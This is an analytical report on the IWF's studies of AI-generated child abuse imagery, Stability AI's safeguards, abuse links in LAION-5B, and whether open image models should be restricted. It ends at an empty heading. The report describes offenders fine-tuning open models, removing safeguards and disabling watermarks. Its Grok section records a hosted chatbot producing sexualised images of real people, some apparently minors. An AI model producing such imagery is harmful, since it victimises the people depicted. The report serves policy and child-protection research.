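# The Internet Watch Foundation's findings on AI-generated abuse imagery and the debate over open image models

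## What did the Internet Watch Foundation find, and how far do its numbers carry?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Since 2023, some of the imagery its analysts find has been generated or edited with AI. The charity uses the term AI CSAM for images and videos of this kind that are criminal under UK law. It published its first study in October 2023, the month before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and an update in July 2024. Both times it concluded that offenders were mainly using image generators that anyone can download and run at home. People soon cited the findings in the debate over whether companies should release such models openly.

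### The charity, the two laws and the models

According to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), technology companies, government, global funders and the public pay for the charity's work. Its hotline acts on tips from the public and outside partners, and also runs its own searches. Analysts may search the publicly accessible internet, including the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity and location. They may not search peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats or most paywalled content, which are left to the police.

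An analyst who grades an AI image applies two statutes. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children. An image counts as a pseudo-photograph if it "appears to be a photograph", and a prosecutor does not have to prove how it was made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a crime to possess a prohibited image of a child, usually a drawing, cartoon or animation. Which statute applies depends on how realistic the image is, and the IWF admits that its analysts can find this hard to judge. If an image falls under neither statute, the IWF cannot act on it, regardless of how the people sharing it view it.

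Analysts also sort pseudo-photographs into the severity categories that courts use in sentencing. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity. Category C covers all other indecent images.

The software at issue is the text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. A closed model, such as Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E, runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a request or check a picture before releasing it. An open model, which the IWF calls "open-source", has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run offline and alter. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion was the leading open image model in 2023. The general-purpose version that a developer releases is called the base model, and a version trained further on extra images for a narrower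 purpose is called a fine-tuned model. A developer can keep sexual images out of a base model's training data, as Stability AI did from version 2.0 onward, but cannot control what other people train the model on afterwards.

### One forum in September 2023

The first report centres on a count of every AI-generated image that users posted to one dark-web forum in September 2023. IWF staff found 20,254 and set aside 9,146 that contained no children or were clearly not criminal. Twelve analysts then spent a total of 87.5 hours assessing the remaining 11,108, which staff had judged most likely to be criminal, or about 28 seconds per image.

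The analysts judged 2,978 images to be criminal, of which 2,562 were pseudo-photographs and 416 were prohibited images. These made up 27% of the images they assessed and 15% of the 20,254 AI images of all kinds on the forum that month. More than half of the images they assessed and discounted showed a child but no sexual activity.

Most of the pseudo-photographs depicted children between 7 and 13, and 99.6% depicted girls. By severity, 22% fell into Category A, 22% into B and 56% into C. The shares for all the criminal content the IWF handled in 2022 were similar, at 20%, 26% and 54%. The IWF took this as evidence that AI CSAM resembles other abuse imagery and does not tend to be more extreme, contrary to what some analyses had suggested.

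That inference is weaker than it looks, for reasons the IWF itself gave. It had surveyed only one forum, whose users preferred milder imagery and imagery of girls, and a few regular posters had supplied large batches of the images. The nearly three thousand criminal images are therefore not independent observations, and their severity mix reflects the tastes of one community and the habits of a handful of people within it. A forum with other tastes could have produced quite different shares.

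### The same forum six months later

IWF staff returned to the forum for *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) and collected the AI images posted over another 30 days, from 9 March to 7 April 2024. This time they removed duplicates and graded every remaining image, which took twelve analysts 130.5 hours.

| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted, with duplicates | 20,254 | 13,906 |
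| Images assessed | 11,108, selected as likeliest to be criminal | 12,148, all that remained without duplicates |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Criminal share of images assessed | 27% | 29% |
| Criminal images as a share of all posted | 15% | 25% |
| Category A share of pseudo-photographs | 22% | 32% |
| Deepfake videos | 0 | 9 |

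Users posted 31% fewer AI images than before, but analysts found 18% more criminal ones. Views of new AI threads rose by 22%, although the IWF did not know the number of unique visitors, so it could not tell whether more people were looking. The nine videos were deepfakes, by which the IWF means real footage that someone has altered with AI, typically to put another person's face on it.

The two columns are hard to compare because the IWF changed how it selected images for grading. In 2023 analysts graded only images that colleagues had already picked out as likely to be criminal, while in 2024 they graded images without that first selection. The shares of 27% and 29% therefore measure different things. As a share of all images posted, criminal images rose from 15% to 25%, but duplicates make this comparison unreliable too. The IWF removed duplicates before grading in 2024 but described no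 such step for 2023, when its total included them.

Repeated images may have inflated the 2023 count of 2,978, while the sift may have lowered it by leaving out criminal images. If 534 of the 9,146 images set aside in the sift, about 6%, were criminal, the whole rise would disappear. The IWF called those images clearly non-criminal, so an error that large seems unlikely, but its analysts did not grade them. The safest reading is that the number of criminal AI images on this forum did not fall, while the total number of AI images did.

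In the summary of its 2024 report, the IWF stated that 90% of assessed images were realistic enough for the law on photographs to apply. This figure directly follows the total of 3,512 criminal images, but it is a share of all 12,148 images assessed, criminal or not. Subtracting the 527 prohibited images and another 651 that analysts had discounted as non-photographic leaves 10,970, or 90%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 82%, which the IWF uses for its comparison. Realism therefore rose by eight points across all assessed images, which included pictures of adults and innocuous pictures of children. Among the criminal images it stayed flat, at 86% in 2023 and 85% in 2024 (2,985 pseudo-photographs out of 3,512). The charity pointed out that some of the people making this material prefer a cartoon style, so the share will probably never reach 100%.

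The clearest change between the two studies was in severity, with Category A rising from 22% to 32% of pseudo-photographs and Category C falling from 56% to 46%. The IWF suggested that the technology and its users had become better at complex scenes with several people, which image models had long handled badly. This is plausible and consistent with the appearance of videos, but the study can't separate it from the effect of a change in who was posting. The IWF noted that the forum's regular posters had partly changed since September, and a few new contributors who preferred more severe material could have raised Category A's share by ten points without any technical advance.

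In the repeat, analysts also looked more closely at images that fell below the criminal threshold. They judged that a reasonable person would find 2,980 of the non-criminal images of children, or 42%, sexually exploitative. A count limited to criminal images therefore leaves out much of what this forum's users shared for sexual reasons.

### What ties the images to open models

The IWF did not establish the origin of most of the images it graded. Its case that open models were the source rests on what forum users wrote to one another, the model files they exchanged, and data embedded in a minority of the images.

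On the forums, the IWF found an "overwhelming consensus" in favour of one open-source solution. Users regarded online services as a security risk, and some complained that word filters had blocked them. The IWF itself judged in 2023 that DALL-E and Midjourney moderated this kind of content very effectively. The forum posts are decent evidence of what experienced users recommend, since they have little reason to mislead each other, but poor evidence of how widely each tool is used, because the people who write advice are not a representative sample of those who make images.

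The exchange of model files is harder to dismiss. In 2023 the IWF counted just over 100 posts on a single forum in which users claimed to be sharing models fine-tuned on abuse material. It had no remit to test the files, so it could count only claims. In 2024 it identified a webpage with links to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. This kind of training requires access to a model's weights, which closed services do not provide, so the circulation of the files suggests that their makers were building on open models. *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* also reports that 35% of the apparently CSAM-trained models linked on the forum were for a more recent base model, and the rest were for older ones.

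Metadata, the technical record that software can attach to a picture, is the most direct evidence but also the scarcest. Of the 12,148 images in the second snapshot, 1,675 (14%) carried useful metadata, and the great majority of these had passed through one popular interface. The metadata identified the main model for 1,290 images, and for at least 897 of those (70%), anybody could download that model from a public site. The IWF inferred that up to 30% may have involved models fine-tuned on abuse material. The public sites also host versions that users have fine-tuned for pornography and other purposes, so the 897 images are evidence about the wider supply of open models, not only the base models that companies released.

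They are also only 7% of the images assessed. Posters tend to edit metadata for a whole batch at once, so the images that kept theirs probably came from the same few sets and people, as the IWF warned. The IWF also attributed the missing metadata in 86% of the images to the use of open models. That inference is weak because, as the charity noted in its 2023 report, people can add metadata to any image or remove it. Missing metadata is therefore compatible with the use of an open model but isn't evidence of it.

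The IWF's public reports do not identify Stable Diffusion as the source of the snapshot images. The IWF describes it as the leading open text-to-image model and discusses Stability AI's terms of use and data filtering, but it redacts the names of the tools that offenders prefer. A claim that the IWF traced the images to Stable Diffusion would need another source, such as staff remarks to journalists, which would be weaker evidence than a published count.

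Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, does name the model. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. Thorn found that dark-web communities usually used a model based on version 1.5 and trained further on adult sexual images. This agrees with the IWF's broad finding, which came from a separate investigation, but Thorn did not publish a percentage for the model's use.

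People can also make abuse imagery without running an open model themselves. Two of the webpages the IWF acted on between April 2023 and March 2024 related to commercial AI pornography sites, where customers type a request and download nothing. These sites usually have a base model built in, so they may still depend on a model that another company released.

### How large a share

AI material made up a very small share of what the IWF handled in 2023. The charity counts reports, each usually covering one webpage, which may hold a single image or thousands. In its July 2024 update, it counted 220 reports with AI-generated content, criminal or not, among 392,660 in 2023, or 0.06%. Among reports from the public, which it considered a better guide to what people come across online, the share was 0.16%. It described the rise as "gradual and not exponential". In the United States, the National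 Center for Missing and Exploited Children recorded generative AI in about 4,700 of more than 36 million reports that year, or 0.01%, though it collects reports differently.

Even the 2023 total is slightly uncertain. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, a page of figures for that year, lists 51 reports with criminal AI images and 228 others with AI content, which makes 279 rather than 220. The IWF does not explain the difference. The share is below 0.1% with either figure.

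In June 2023, Thorn found that photorealistic AI material made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, and a later update put the share at around 1%. Thorn's estimate is more than ten times the IWF's 0.06%, but the two don't conflict because Thorn counted files where offenders gather, while the IWF counted webpages across the parts of the internet it is allowed to search. One webpage can hold thousands of files, and the IWF noted in 2023 that people share AI CSAM in bulk more often than almost any other type of content, so AI material will tend to make up a smaller share of webpages than of images.

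### The counts from 2024 to 2026

Later totals are much larger, and the IWF has published them in several units that can't be converted into one another. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 245 reports with criminal AI content in 2024, up 380% from 51 in 2023. Of these, 193 contained realistic imagery and 52 contained prohibited images. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports for 2025, up 154%, but this figure includes only realistic imagery, so it should be compared with the 193 reports from 2024, not the full 245.

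AI videos rose most steeply. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that analysts assessed 13 criminal AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. AI accounted for 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos assessed in 2025, compared with 1% of the still images. Of the AI videos, 65% were Category A, compared with 43% of the other videos. The IWF thought the release of several open video models during 2025 might have contributed to the rise, but said this was based on its analysts' observations, not on data it records. The link is therefore an informed impression, without even the partial metadata available for the 2024 images.

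The number of realistic AI still images the IWF recorded fell by about a third in 2025. It recorded 7,063 realistic AI items in 2024, all but 13 of them stills, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 stills for 2025. The 14% rise to 8,029 items announced in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) combines images and videos, and videos account for all of the growth. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that volume and severity have "increased exponentially". The increase in videos may justify that language, but the 14% rise in the combined total does not.

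Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that analysts assessed 6,310 AI images as criminal in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The count covers only still images. The charity had earlier given the 2025 total as 4,586, but the difference is too small to affect the result. The six-month count was about 40% higher than the total for 2025, but 2025 was a low year, and 6,310 is still below the roughly 7,050 images of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the year's total would be about 12,600, well above those of 2024 and 2025.

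These totals also depend on how the IWF labels and looks for images. In 2024 analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reported that by 2026 they were also going by obvious mistakes in the picture. As those mistakes disappear, more AI images will pass as photographs, so the counts are minimums and may miss a growing share of the material. Searching harder for AI material raises the counts, and the IWF acknowledges that its video total depends partly on where its analysts were looking. The charity keeps its snapshot studies out of the yearly report counts. In 2024, 30 days on one forum yielded 3,512 criminal images, nearly half as many as the 7,644 items that analysts found through reports in the whole year.

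## How did Stability AI respond?

Stability AI began changing its models almost a year before the IWF's first report, so its measures are only partly a response to the charity's findings. Most of them apply to models the company later built alone or services it runs itself. They do not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which a different company released and which Thorn found was the version offenders used most.

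### Who released the early versions

The CompVis research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and the New York company Runway first developed Stable Diffusion, with computing power from Stability AI, a London start-up. According to Thorn, Stability AI also helped fund LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the training images.

Stability AI announced the public release of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in August 2022. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that the model came with a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which anyone redistributing the model had to pass on. The licence forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors. The package also included a classifier that removed unwanted pictures, though the company noted that users could readily adjust its settings. Neither safeguard could stop a determined user, because the classifier ran on the user's own computer and the company had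 no way to see whether anyone was breaking the licence.

Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Stability AI asked the site to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request. The request, as Hugging Face described it, concerned only ownership, though some users guessed that Stability AI had been holding the model back to make it safer.

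In later statements, the company distinguished the joint project from its own work. In May 2023 Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion. Two months later Brooks (2023), testifying for the company in the Senate, said it had taken over exclusive development in 2022. These statements can both be true, but the distinction matters because the company vouches for its data filtering only in versions it developed exclusively. That excludes versions 1.4 and 1.5, even though Stability AI itself had announced version 1.4 to the public.

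### The filtering of version 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after removing pornographic images from the training data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not contain both children and pornography, so the developer had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual content). Mostaque was concerned that image models can combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Stability AI had to act before release because it could not screen requests to a downloaded model.

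Filtering the training data changes the model itself, so every downloaded copy is affected until someone trains that copy further. When users accused the company of censorship, Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted sexual content could fine-tune the model to put it back. He also said it is much easier to add material to a trained model than to take it out.

Users could also stay with the older versions, which were still free to use. Many saw the new version as a step back, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, partly because it no longer imitated famous artists on request. A year later, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Study shows AI image-generators being trained on explicit photos of children* that newer versions had made harmful content much harder to create, but that an older one remained the most popular model for explicit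 imagery. The filtering seems to have made the new models safer without drawing people away from the old ones.

In 2023 Stability AI told the press that it prohibited using its models to make abuse imagery. It could enforce that ban on its own services by closing accounts, but for people running the model on their own computers, the ban was only a licence term.

### Abuse images in the training data

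In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the nonprofit LAION, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. The dataset lists more than five billion image addresses with captions, and anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images separately. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) tried to measure how much abuse material the list pointed to.

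Researchers cannot legally search for such images, so the team worked with hashes, the digital fingerprints that child-protection bodies keep of known abuse images. Thiel described the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team submitted the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be pornographic to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such images, checked the matches. The team then found and submitted entries similar to the confirmed ones. It also used a Thorn classifier to flag images that might not yet be on any list, and compared the dataset's fingerprints with a hash list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the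 Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel considered this an undercount because about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times higher.

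LAION disagreed. It checked the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, and against Stanford's own hashes, and found 2,236 matching links. LAION (2024) called this an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images that those organisations already knew about, whereas Thiel's guess allows for others. Even on his highest estimate, abuse images made up less than a thousandth of one per cent of the dataset.

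The Stanford report said that so few images probably have some influence on a model, especially where pictures of the same victim recur, but not necessarily a drastic one beyond the model's existing ability to combine sexual activity with children. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on only parts of LAION-5B, so 3,226 is not the number of abuse images in any one version's training data.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford published. It complained that it had heard of the finding from the press rather than the researchers, and that this had delayed its response. In August 2024 it released a new version with 2,236 links removed.

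Stability AI replied that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and that its filters kept unsafe content from reaching the models. LAION's later analysis gives this some support. The overwhelming majority of the matched images had a pornography score above 0.99 out of 1, so a pornography filter would probably have removed most of them before version 2.0 was trained on the data. The high scores may partly reflect where Stanford looked first. Stability AI's defense does not apply to the first versions, whose training data, according to Thiel, had included the material rated as pornographic.

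### What became of version 1.5

Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering version 1.5 for download. Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian centre's director of information technology, told O'Brien and Hadero that this would not recover the copies people already had.

Hugging Face hosted the model for another eight months. In the summer of 2024, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute found that it had been downloaded there more than six million times in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Before Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August, the article's two writers had asked Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, why they still offered it. The writers believed their questions had prompted the removal, but ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers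 say* reported that Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining.

The removal did little to limit access. Civitai still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By 7 September a community account had put a copy back on Hugging Face. That copy was still there in November 2025, when the site showed 2.36 million downloads. Such counts include repeated and automated downloads, so they do not measure how many people use the model.

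Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5 and that it had put "robust safeguards" in later models. The statement is accurate about the release but omits that the company helped pay for the model and its training data.

### The commitments of 2024

In April 2024 Stability AI and nine other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Civitai, signed a set of child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promised to find, remove and report abuse images in its training data, keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, test models for their ability to produce abuse imagery, and attach a record of origin to everything they generated. It also promised to publish a progress report every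 year from 2025.

The IWF (2024) announced in July that Stability AI had become a member. Membership gave the company access to the charity's list of hashes of confirmed abuse images. A developer can use the list to screen training data and to block known images that customers upload. The list is much less useful against newly generated images, which are not on it until someone finds and confirms them. The company also cannot use it to check what people make on their own computers.

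### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Stability AI's current safety page, *Stable Safety*, separates what the company does to its models from what it does on its own services. The company's latest annual transparency report, for April 2024 to April 2025, gives more detail. Most of the controls work only while the model is running on the company's servers.

| Measure | On Stability AI's own services | On downloaded weights |
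|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting children | Staff can warn users or close their accounts | The licence forbids it, but the company cannot see what users do |
| Filtered training data and safety training before release | Built into the model | Built into the model, but further training can undo them |
| Filters on requests and generated pictures | The company runs them on its servers | The company cannot make users run them |
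| Comparison of uploads with known abuse images | The company blocks matches | The company never receives the images |
| Record of origin in the file | The company attaches it to images and videos | The company has not built it in |
| Human review and reports to NCMEC | 13 reports in the year | The company has nothing to review |

The 13 reports are a poor measure of how often people misuse the models. They came from the company's own services, and one user could account for several. Since the forum users in the IWF's studies avoided online services, one would expect a low figure even if misuse of the downloaded models were common.

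### Evidence on whether the company kept its promises

There is little outside evidence about Stability AI's response. Thorn collected progress reports from the companies that had signed the principles but, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), did not confirm or audit any of them. Stability AI was one of five companies that chose to meet the reporting requirement with a document they had already published. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, lists Stability AI as a new member in its *Annual transparency report 2025*, but the listing does not show how the company's models perform.

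Stability AI reported that it had tested all its generative models and found no problems related to child abuse imagery. The tests used requests for adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in. The company also said that a British police unit had tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and had been unable to produce abuse images. The police test is the closest to an outside test, although the account of it comes from the company.

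Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) was independent and much harsher. The American nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families, rated Stable Diffusion "high" risk and called it "wildly unsafe" four months after the company signed the principles. But it assessed the product as a whole rather than checking each promise.

Stability AI's own transparency report provides the clearest evidence that the company fell short of its promises. It had promised to find and remove abuse images from its training data, but it had compared only "a subset" of its current data with the hash lists from Thorn and the IWF. It found no matches, but this check did not cover the rest of the data. The company also ran pornography filters on its training data. It had also promised to include a record of origin "by default in any image or video that our models output". By its own account,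 it had done this for images and videos made through its paid developer interface, but not for its openly released models.

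## Do the findings count against releasing image models openly?

The IWF's findings are evidence against releasing some image models openly, but they do not settle whether companies should stop open releases altogether. The IWF found that offenders on the forums preferred open models, but its findings cannot show how much abuse imagery those people would have made with closed services or older software. Much of the policy debate is about how much more they made because open models were available.

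### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting open image models runs as follows:

1. Anyone can download an open model and run it offline.
2. Neither the developer nor anyone else can then see what a user makes with it.
3. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.
4. The developer cannot recall the model once people have copies.
5. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, check pictures and close accounts.
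6. Open release therefore gives offenders a lasting tool that a closed service would deny them, so governments should restrict it.

In 2023 the IWF wrote that people who run a model offline face "little or no risk of detection", whereas it rated the controls on DALL-E and Midjourney as highly effective. OpenAI, which makes DALL-E, and Midjourney both restricted their training data and blocked certain requests.

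The Internet Watch Foundation did not go as far as opposing open release. It asked for "proper regulatory oversight" of models before companies put them on the market or make them open-source, which would cover closed models too. It also wrote that there was "no simple solution" such as condemning companies that make their models open-source, and that both open and closed approaches had risks and benefits.

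### How defenders of openness reply

Running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer. The IWF found that the realism of the images depended on people's technical expertise, computing power and time. These requirements limit misuse less than it might seem, because one skilled person can fine-tune a model for many others to use, and customers of commercial sites don't need to set anything up. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that many image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook by early 2024.

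Offline use also has legitimate value. A hospital or bank can use an open model without sending confidential data to another company. That benefit is clearer for a model that reads medical records than for one that draws pictures, but image models have serious uses too. Brooks (2023) mentioned photo editing, architectural design and research into diagnosing complex disorders in his Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*.

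In a letter to two senators, Stability AI (2023) responded to the lack of monitoring by arguing that openness allows a different kind of oversight. Researchers and authorities can audit an open model, it said, whereas with a closed one "risk management may depend on trust in the developer". But an audit shows what a model can do, not what a particular user is doing with it. Brooks also argued that open models let new firms compete without spending millions on training their own.

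The best example of outside scrutiny in this field is Stanford's discovery of links to abuse images in LAION-5B, which was possible because the data was open: LAION had published its list of links. But a company can release a model's weights and keep its training data secret, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone do not guarantee transparency.

Safeguards on closed services also fail. In early 2024, people used a closed model to make sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. But a company can fix its filter after such a failure, whereas the developer of a downloaded model cannot change the copies people already have.

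An open release is irreversible, which also limits what a restriction could achieve. Offenders already have Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a ban on future releases would not take it from them. It could only deny them whatever a new model does better. That may be very little if the new model generates still images, but it may have been a great deal for the first good open video models, if the IWF was right to suspect that they contributed to the rise in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

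### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging such cases by marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology. A language model that repeats facts about a virus adds little risk if anyone can look them up online. An image model fine-tuned on pictures of one person may add a lot, because it lets people without editing skills do what used to take skill and time in Photoshop.

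The test has six steps. A researcher first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The researcher then establishes how much of the harm exists without open models and what defences society already has. After that, the researcher looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how easily new defences could counter that increase, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

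The team applied the test to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as phishing, disinformation or biological weapons. It judged six incomplete, meaning they did not by themselves show an increased risk from open models. The exception was a study of AI CSAM that Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff published in June 2023 for the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn. They found that most computer-generated abuse imagery came from Stable Diffusion models, and that people had disabled the watermarking. They also described the harm to known victims whose likeness offenders reuse, and the extra work for moderators and police.

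This rating carries some weight because the 25 people who wrote the paper include staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models. But the rating applies to the Stanford and Thorn study, not to the IWF's, which came out four months later. It also measures only whether a study dealt with every step, not how large the risk is.

One of the steps is weaker than its rating suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accepted Thorn's June 2023 figure of less than 1% of abuse files as the level of harm without open models. But open models were already available by then, since Stable Diffusion had been publicly released ten months earlier. A true baseline would have to come from before August 2022.

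The paper also applies the test to sexual images of people made without their consent. It finds a "considerable marginal risk" from open models and few good defences. The team considers it "generally not feasible" to prevent the spread of general-purpose image models, but thinks a crackdown on models tailored to making such images is both feasible and warranted.

Even a clear result from the test would not be enough to decide whether to release a model because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the test offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness.

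### The American review

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of openly released models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, conducted the review, received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024.

The NTIA's chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being* concludes that, for abuse imagery, open models represent "an increase in marginal risk" over both closed models and existing technologies because of how much material they can produce and how quickly. It warns that this volume could overwhelm platforms and the police. It also states that open models generate most of this imagery, but gives no source for that claim.

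The agency found that open models make child abuse imagery worse. It cited the IWF's 2023 report three times, on the harm such imagery does, on apps that remove clothes from photographs, and on realism. For the comparison with closed models, it relied on Kapoor and colleagues, whose detailed analysis concerns a related problem, intimate images made without consent.

The NTIA's overall recommendation in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) was much more cautious. The agency found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and to be ready to restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew.

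These two conclusions are compatible because they concern different models. The president's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. No open text-to-image model then had more than 10 billion, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, so a restriction at that threshold would not have applied to any version of Stable Diffusion. The NTIA acknowledged in *Policy Approaches* that people make AI CSAM with models well below that threshold.

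Both sides could therefore find support in the same review. Thorn, which cites the IWF's 2023 report, wrote that offenders "primarily misuse broadly shared and open-source generative AI models". In its comment to the agency, Stability AI argued that open models "play a vital role in promoting transparency and competition in AI". When the review came out, Public Knowledge, an American technology policy campaign group, emphasised the review's finding of "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions on the wide availability of model weights". That fairly describes the overall conclusion, but it does not rule out restrictions on the much smaller models that offenders were using.

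### Grok and the contrast with closed services

The IWF's favourable view of closed services in 2023 rested on two companies that had chosen to block sexual content. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, runs on company servers too. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok in large numbers to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, into sexualised images, and it posted the results publicly.

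One analysis estimated that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour in early January. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the turn of the year, 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined 800 items of recovered content and found that almost 10% were photorealistic sexual images of people who looked very young. These researchers did not grade images under UK law, so their figures are not comparable with the IWF's.

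xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, though anyone could still use the editing button on X or the separate app. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing on X, but some users still found that it did. People were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June 2026.

Grok is a counterexample to the general claim that closed services keep this material out. Hosting made matters worse in one respect, because users needed no skill or equipment and the service published the images to a large audience. Stability AI's 2023 warning about having to trust the developer applies here.

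The case does not disprove the claim that a host can act. Within days, xAI was able to change what every user could do, though the change was incomplete. Governments could also put pressure on the company. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok and restored access within weeks, Malaysia and the Philippines after the company had added or promised safeguards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and was still reporting on it in October (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). No government could do the same about copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on home computers.

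The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends on the closed service it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, and advised examining their actual safeguards. An unfiltered open model adds a serious risk compared with DALL-E as the IWF described it, but less compared with Grok in January 2026.

### Measures between a ban and free release

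Developers can clean a model's training data before they release it. Thorn called Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a uniquely high risk", partly because its training data included abuse images and mixed explicit pictures of adults with ordinary pictures of children. Deleting the abuse images alone would therefore not have been enough. When version 2.0 was released, offenders could keep using its unfiltered predecessor, so filtering should help most in a new kind of model, such as a video generator, that has no unfiltered predecessor.

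Testing before release could catch a model that readily produces abuse imagery, but a useful test would also have to account for what the model can do after someone trains it further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends matching the scrutiny to a model's abilities, with the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones. This is a poor guide for abuse imagery, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a small model and its main attraction for offenders was the absence of controls.

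Rules for model-sharing sites are more promising for models fine-tuned on abuse images than for popular base models. If a site deletes a popular base model, some of its many legitimate users will upload it again, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A site loses nothing by deleting a model fine-tuned on abuse images because, as the IWF argued, it has no legitimate users. But such models are hard to recognise, since the IWF noted in 2023 that it is technically hard to prove what someone trained a model on. It was also unclear at the time whether the IWF, a regulator or the police could require a legitimate site to remove one. Site rules also do not affect the copies that offenders exchange on the dark web.

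The IWF also asked search engines to stop listing links to fine-tuned models known to be connected with abuse imagery. Delisting would mostly hinder newcomers, because experienced users get their links from one another. It is still worth doing, since it would have almost no effect on legitimate users.

There is little public evidence on how well these measures work. The companies' progress reports are unaudited and help little. According to the 2026 framework, most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with closed models and existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues had identified this as the main gap more than two years earlier.

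### Open language models

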